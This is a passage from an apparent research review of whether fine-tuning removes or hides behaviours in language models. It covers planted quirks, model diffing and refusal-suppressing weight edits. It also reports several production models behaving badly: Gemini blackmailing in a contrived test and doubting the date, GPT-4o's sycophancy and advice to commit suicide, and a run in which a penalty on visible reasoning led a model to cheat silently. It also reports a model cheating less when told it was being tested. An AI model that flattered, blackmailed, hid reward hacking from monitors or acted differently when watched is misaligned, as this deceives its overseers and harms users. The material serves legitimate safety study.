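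If fine-tuning generally adds wrappers, an ability from pretraining should be hard to remove and a behaviour added later should be easy to lose. The planted backdoors that survived retraining of all the weights are exceptions to the second prediction. Jain and colleagues mostly used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and higher rates changed the old abilities more. Lubana and colleagues' classifiers showed the same dependence on learning rate, so the finding that fine-tuning leaves the mechanism intact is partly a result of using low learning rates.

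Shortcuts learned during fine-tuning may be easier to remove afterwards. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted language models' original weights from their fine-tuned weights and split the difference into components ordered by size. Keeping only the largest components made the models rely less on shortcuts. In toxic comment detection, where mentions of particular groups of people serve as a shortcut, the accuracy gap between types of comment shrank by up to a factor of five, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping the smallest components or random ones did not have the same effect, nor did fine-tuning with a LoRA of the same rank. Sun and Troitskii call the evidence preliminary. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the shortcut, so it cannot remove a shortcut already in the pretrained model.

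### How visible a planted behaviour is

If fine-tuning makes only a small addition to a network, comparing the network before and after should reveal what was added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, made this comparison for 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. When they amplified this average difference and added it back into the fine-tuned model, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

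GPT-5 was given these results and asked to work out what each model had been trained to do. When it could also put five test questions to each model, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the internal evidence, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace appears to be a kind of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the input. Removing the average difference from the models' activity made their predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Broad chat training, whose examples have no common subject, left little or no detectable trace. Behaviours created by narrow fine-tuning may therefore differ internally from those that arise in a developer's normal training, even if they look the same from outside.

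Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But in some models the mixture also weakened the planted belief, which could be why the trace faded.

Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by training models to show a behaviour about equally often. Their 61 models, all with about a billion parameters, each had one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They introduced each quirk in seven ways. Six were separate fine-tuning runs on example answers, synthetic documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. For the seventh, they altered some of the preference pairs in the model's normal post-training, so the model learned the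 quirk along with everything else at that stage.

They then tried to detect the quirks with four inspection methods. How easy a quirk was to detect varied widely, even between models that showed it at nearly the same rate. Quirks from the altered post-training were usually among the hardest to find, but the ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the inspection method. Even writing new training data for the same quirk changed the results. Changing the order of the data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

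When behaviour rates were matched, mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect on how visible the quirk was. One inspection method has a second language model answer questions about the first one's activity. In eight comparisons using this method, mixing clearly lowered visibility twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Szablewski and colleagues found a stronger effect when they copied a quirk by training a fresh model on the answers of a model that had it. The same method succeeded 16% of the time on the copies and 41% on directly trained models. The researchers suggest that the copies learn the quirk from otherwise normal answers and so avoid the odd style of purpose-written training data.

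How a model learned a behaviour can therefore affect the behaviour's internal form even when its outward strength is the same. Szablewski and colleagues did not try to train the quirks away, so it is unknown whether their origin also affects how easily later training removes them.

The 61 models also leave out some origins, since none learned its quirk from pretraining or from RL on its own answers. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this. For RL, Rajani, Gema and colleagues made a preliminary comparison in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, training the same model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT. SFT changed the weights more, and also changed more of the middle layers' feed-forward blocks, which the researchers suspected of storing knowledge. To test whether those changes caused the knowledge loss they saw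 after SFT, they froze parts of the model during training. One knowledge test improved and others got worse, so the cause remains unclear.

### A behaviour that returned although the edit remained

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that looking for a known change in the weights can mislead, even though it seems a more direct check than looking for traces. They made small, targeted edits to the weights of five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and another made answers shorter. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data and measured both the behaviour and how much of the edit remained.

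The first edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After SFT on a general instruction dataset, in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. But fine-tuning reversed at most 0.8% of the change to the weights in any run with either edit. Across 20 runs, the amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with how far the weights had recovered their original strength in the edited direction.

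A behaviour can return while the edit that removed it stays in place. Suppose two pathways in a network contribute 3 and 0 to the logit for a behaviour, and an edit sets the first contribution to 0. Training that favours the behaviour can then raise the second contribution to 3, restoring the behaviour to its original strength. Anyone inspecting the first pathway would still find the edit intact. Glass and colleagues did not trace how the behaviour returned in their models, so it is unknown whether it returned through existing pathways or new ones.

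The models' developers had trained them to refuse long before the edit. That may be why so few examples were enough to bring refusal back, but there was no control model that had never learned to refuse. Recovery also varied between models. After SFT, Llama-3-8B refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 98% before the edit, while SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original rate of about 60%. The shorter answers lasted better on average, perhaps because the training data contained little that specifically encouraged long ones.

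RL with a reward model restored almost no refusals, leaving the average rate at 7%. This fits the argument that RL can reinforce only what a model already does, since the edited models hardly ever refused. But the RL runs used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method.

### From internal evidence to claims about removal

Examining a network's internals can show that an ability survived fine-tuning more easily than it can show that the ability was removed. If deleting a dozen neurons brings an old ability back, the ability was still in the network. Probe results are less conclusive, because a probe that finds nothing may have missed an ability represented in a form it cannot read, and the network may not use what a probe does find.

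*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) illustrates the last problem with chest X-rays. The researchers examined a network that divides an image into patches and uses 144 attention heads to select information from them. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head concentrated far more on the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, than on the lungs. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in these images and did not change in the others. After they fine-tuned the whole network on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123. They argue that the stamped text helps to predict disease in the training data, so the training loss never penalises reading it.

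However, disabling the head in another classifier of the same type changed only 5% of its diagnoses, and disabling two further heads changed 10%. In neither case were the affected X-rays more likely than the rest to get a different diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network spreads the information from the text over many components. The diagnoses may also never have depended on the text. The head showed the same preference in a network pretrained on everyday photographs, before any training on X-rays, so it may just respond to sharp contrast. A behavioural test, painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes, would help to decide between these explanations. Only a behavioural test could show whether the persona feature that stayed slightly active in OpenAI's realigned models matters, too.

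Some recent work tries to predict relearning from the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that how far unlearning moves a model's weights poorly predicts whether the forgotten material will return. It proposes a score that is higher when the changes are concentrated in weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoid those that matter for everything else. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) extends the test of paths between networks to unlearned models. Two such models count as connected if there is a path between them along which the loss stays low on the material to keep and high on the material to forget. This test can show whether two unlearning methods reached related solutions, but both models could still recover what they forgot after only a few training steps. A score computed from the weights could save developers many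 relearning experiments, but they would first need to run some to check whether it is accurate for behaviours of different origins.

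## What developers have seen in production models

Developers also find faults that nobody planted in the models they sell or use internally. Removal methods are ultimately meant for these faults, but their origins are much harder to establish than those of planted faults. By the time testers notice a fault, the model has usually gone through pretraining, SFT and RL, and the fault could come from any one of these stages or from several. Developers can narrow down the origin by stopping training early or repeating a stage with different data, and Google DeepMind did both in 2026.

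### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that researchers trained only on Gemini's SFT data after pretraining. The production versions had also gone through the later training stages. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. In another test, the model had to optimise a program against a timing script that it could not edit, and a grader counted how often it cheated.

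The two kinds of model scored much the same throughout. RL had little effect even on cheating, which one might expect it to cause. The researchers had not expected this. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but they do not extend the claim to other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

The comparison does not show how much comes from pretraining and how much from SFT, a question one reader raised in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. Another reader suggested that Google's RL for safety may be weak, in which case the similar scores are little evidence about RL in general. The habits Gemini had after SFT survived the later training, as one would expect if RL leaves most behaviour it does not target unchanged. But it is unclear how much of that training targeted these habits, so their survival is weak evidence that they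 are hard to remove.

### Replacing examples and deleting them

In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reported that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show it and training again often works surprisingly badly. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT: expressing negative emotion when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

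To find where these traits came from, the researchers varied the prompts and the answers in the SFT data separately. They took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of OLMo 3, an open model without the traits, and used them to fine-tune several copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash. One copy was trained on the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written for OLMo. The others were trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

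Flash still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely did neither when trained on the original OLMo answers, even though the prompts and the pretrained model were the same. The answers by Kimi and GLM led to a similar contrast. Models trained on the OLMo answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, but this does not explain the whole difference, because they were also the least likely to take it when they did notice.

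The researchers then changed the answers to only some of the prompts. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 for which either set contained role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern:

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo answers | Present |
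| OLMo answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Deleting 5% to 7% of the data had almost no effect, but replacing the answers in the same examples removed the trait. The coverage argument suggests this is because, after a deletion, the model has no example of what to do when a date comes up, so it extrapolates from Gemini's other answers. Replacing the answers gives it examples of a different response to exactly those prompts, much as targeted training does.

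The follow-up considers seven explanations for the failure of filtering, and the experiments count against some of them:

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Models with the same initial weights pass on traits through unrelated data | Unlikely, since Flash and its Gemini teacher started from different weights |
| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, a character it knows from pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
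| The remaining SFT answers suggest a character who would have the trait | Still possible |
| The SFT prompts do not cover the test situation, so habits from pretraining take over | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, possible for negative emotion |
| The choice of prompts produces the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion |

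Random mixtures of the two sets of answers gave mild support to the idea of an implied character. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers, as if each answer added a little evidence about the kind of assistant that wrote it. Fewer of Gemini's answers were needed to increase blackmail. Its answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset were enough, and for each prompt, Gemini's answer or the OLMo answer was a refusal. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that Flash learned this readiness from its answers.

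Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, but the choice of teacher made no significant difference. OLMo showed less negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash after training on the same data, so the pretrained model also mattered. The origin of this trait is the least clear of the three.

The origins of blackmail and date confusion are better established than those of almost any other fault in a production model. Flash can acquire both from demonstrations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but how Pro acquired them has not been established. The researchers note that once a teacher has a behaviour, for instance from RL, it is easier to pass on to later models. A trait could therefore originate in RL in one generation and look like a product of SFT in the next.

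These results also expose a problem for unlearning, which aims to produce the same model as retraining without the forget set. A model retrained without the examples that mention dates still shows date confusion, so even a perfect unlearning method would not remove it if developers used those examples as the forget set.

### Filtering in an open model

Anyone can inspect OLMo's training data, which makes it easier to check whether a filter has missed something. Rosser and Lee, whose supervisors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, built a small replica of OLMo's SFT stage by training a LoRA on the midtrained version of OLMo 3 7B with about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full SFT dataset. They then looked for the causes of seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid.

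Rosser and Lee scored every training example with several methods, including a language model judge, probes of internal activity and gradient-based estimates of each example's influence. For each behaviour, they deleted the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but deleting the top 10% did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Removing every bold marker from the training answers also did not reduce the share of the model's answers that contained bold text.

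The scoring methods worked well on a fault whose source was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment in 18.7% of answers. Deleting half of the data at random lowered the rate to 13.9%. Deleting the half that the language model scored worst lowered the rate to zero, because that half contained 97% of the risky examples.

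The apparent contrast between planted and natural behaviours comes from two tests that were not equally hard. Filtering could delete half of the data in one and at most a quarter in the other, and the financial advice came from a single narrow dataset. Refusal of harmful requests also doesn't fit the contrast, because it was part of OLMo's normal SFT and filtering still reduced it. Training on programming problems alone did not teach the model to refuse, but adding the examples that the methods had linked to refusal did.

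Most of the other behaviours appeared even after training on programming problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the midtrained model already had them as part of an assistant character, and that almost any SFT brings this character out. OLMo's midtraining data include examples from an earlier instruction dataset that its developers later reused for SFT. Before SFT, only 14.5% of the model's answers were at all usable as those of an assistant. When Rosser and Lee compared only usable answers, the midtrained model was closer to the fine-tuned one on every behaviour, and for some the difference disappeared. A clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, so SFT probably taught those to some extent.

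They also ran SFT on a version of OLMo without midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially at reducing validation of feelings. This supports their explanation, but models that scored lower on the behaviours were often worse assistants overall, so some of the apparent improvement may come from damage to the model's general abilities.

Most of these behaviours thus probably originated in midtraining, even though they became common only after SFT. The evidence comes from a replica that gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. Full SFT on a hundred times as much data could teach some of the same behaviours more directly, and filtering might then have more effect.

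### Harmful advice from a helpful-only model

A fault that no one intended can also grow during harmless training. Wang and colleagues found one in a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations. OpenAI had built this version by removing refusals from the post-training data and then using a reward model to train it to answer every request. The model gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions. In about half of these answers, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions.

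Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on various datasets. Training on harmless material written by people, such as solutions to mathematics problems and ordinary code, as much as tripled its misalignment score, though its answers stayed coherent. The misbehaviour was still mostly of the same few types. Training on synthetic examples of good answers left the score about the same or lowered it.

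The ordinary GPT-4o is a useful but imperfect control. After fine-tuning on the same human-written datasets, it gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time as long as it remained coherent. The harmless data therefore seem to have amplified a fault already in the helpful-only model. But the ordinary model also had safety training, which may have prevented the same data from creating the fault in it.

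By contrast, GPT-4o needed only about 120 good examples to be realigned after training on insecure code. The results may differ because the faults had different origins. Wang and colleagues think the other model's fault probably generalised from its training to answer everything, but they did not trace it to particular data or to the reward. The corrective data also differed. GPT-4o was trained on good synthetic answers it had written itself, while the other model was trained on human-written texts, which were presumably further from what it would have produced. Training on them may have disturbed more of its existing habits, including whatever kept the harmful advice rare. To test this explanation, researchers could train both models on the same questions, using human-written answers in one run and each model's own good answers in another.

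### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-known case in a public product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use people's feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data.

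In an early assessment, OpenAI mainly suspected an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

If that account is right, the model may already have had a tendency to flatter, learned from pretraining text, demonstrations or earlier reward. The primary signal would have suppressed this tendency without removing it. Weakening that signal would then let the tendency return, and the new reward would strengthen it rather than create it. Developers could test this by training the older model further with a weaker primary signal and no new reward, and checking whether flattery still increased.

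OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It says this reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

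Neither emergency measure shows how easily further training could have removed the fault. The new system prompt left the weights unchanged, and the rollback restored the weights from before the update, which undoes a recent fault whatever its origin. With millions of users affected, rolling back was much safer for the company than experimenting with corrective training.

### When a penalty hides the evidence

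OpenAI could see the flattery in GPT-4o's answers, but cheating on a task can be hard to recognise from the result alone. Developers therefore often read a model's written reasoning, where it may openly consider a shortcut. Training can spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning as well.

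The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model discussed shortcuts less openly, with terms related to hacking appearing 61% less often. Over the same period, features typical of cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

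If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheating solutions, then for every 100 at the start, the model would have mentioned the cheating in about 89 and kept silent in 11. At the end there would be 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned cheating would have fallen by only about a tenth. A count of suspicious words would therefore have suggested a far greater improvement than a count of solutions in which the model admitted to cheating, and neither would have shown that cheating had increased.

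Google also had a control, which is unusual in such reports. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure also caused the rise in cheating, which can happen during RL without such a penalty.

A small calculation shows why reward can have this effect. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers cheat and admit it in the reasoning, 10% cheat silently, and 30% are honest, and that 30% of the honest answers succeed. If the penalty applies only to admitted cheating, the average reward is 0 for admitted cheating, 1 for silent cheating and 0.3 for honest work, and the overall average is 0.19. In the simple model of RL, the push on each kind of answer is its share of the answers multiplied by the difference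 between its average reward and the overall average. That gives −0.114 for admitted cheating, 0.081 for silent cheating and 0.033 for honest work. Training would therefore reinforce silent cheating more than twice as strongly as honest work, even though silent cheating was only a third as common at the start.

The run was small and not part of any production model. The origin of the cheating is uncertain, but Google does know that the penalty caused the change in the reasoning. The penalty suppressed a sign of cheating that developers use to measure whether a repair has worked, while the cheating itself still appeared in the solutions. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

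A production model can also behave better when something indicates that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate was 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the other tasks. Some attempts that the grader had marked as cheating first looked like the grader's mistakes, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. The line changed the result on only one task, and the origin of the behaviour is unknown. Still, a developer who tested only with prompts that mention a benchmark could easily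 mistake a behaviour that depends on the prompt for one that training had removed.

### Missing controls and unpublished repairs

OpenAI could test whether user ratings caused GPT-4o's sycophancy by training the same update without them and comparing the two versions. Developers rarely train such a control for a production model because it is expensive, and a company that has withdrawn a faulty model has little commercial reason to build another that may have the same fault. Smaller experiments, such as Google DeepMind's swap of teacher models, can answer part of the question, but they leave out later training stages, which could strengthen or weaken a trait.

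Outside researchers can seldom run the missing experiment because companies keep most of their training data secret. Rosser and Lee could count how many of OLMo's examples mention valid feelings, but only Google can do the same for examples in Gemini's SFT data that express doubt about the date. Outsiders therefore have to study either a small replica trained on known data or a production model whose training history they know only from its developer.

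Unpublished failures make it even harder to compare origins. Suppose that developers try to train away ten faults from SFT and ten from reward, and remove eight of the SFT faults but only two of the reward faults. If they publish only their successes, readers will see ten repairs and might conclude that faults from reward are rarer, when they are just as common and much harder to remove. Rollbacks and new model generations also make the comparison harder, because they can end a fault before anyone has tried to train it away.
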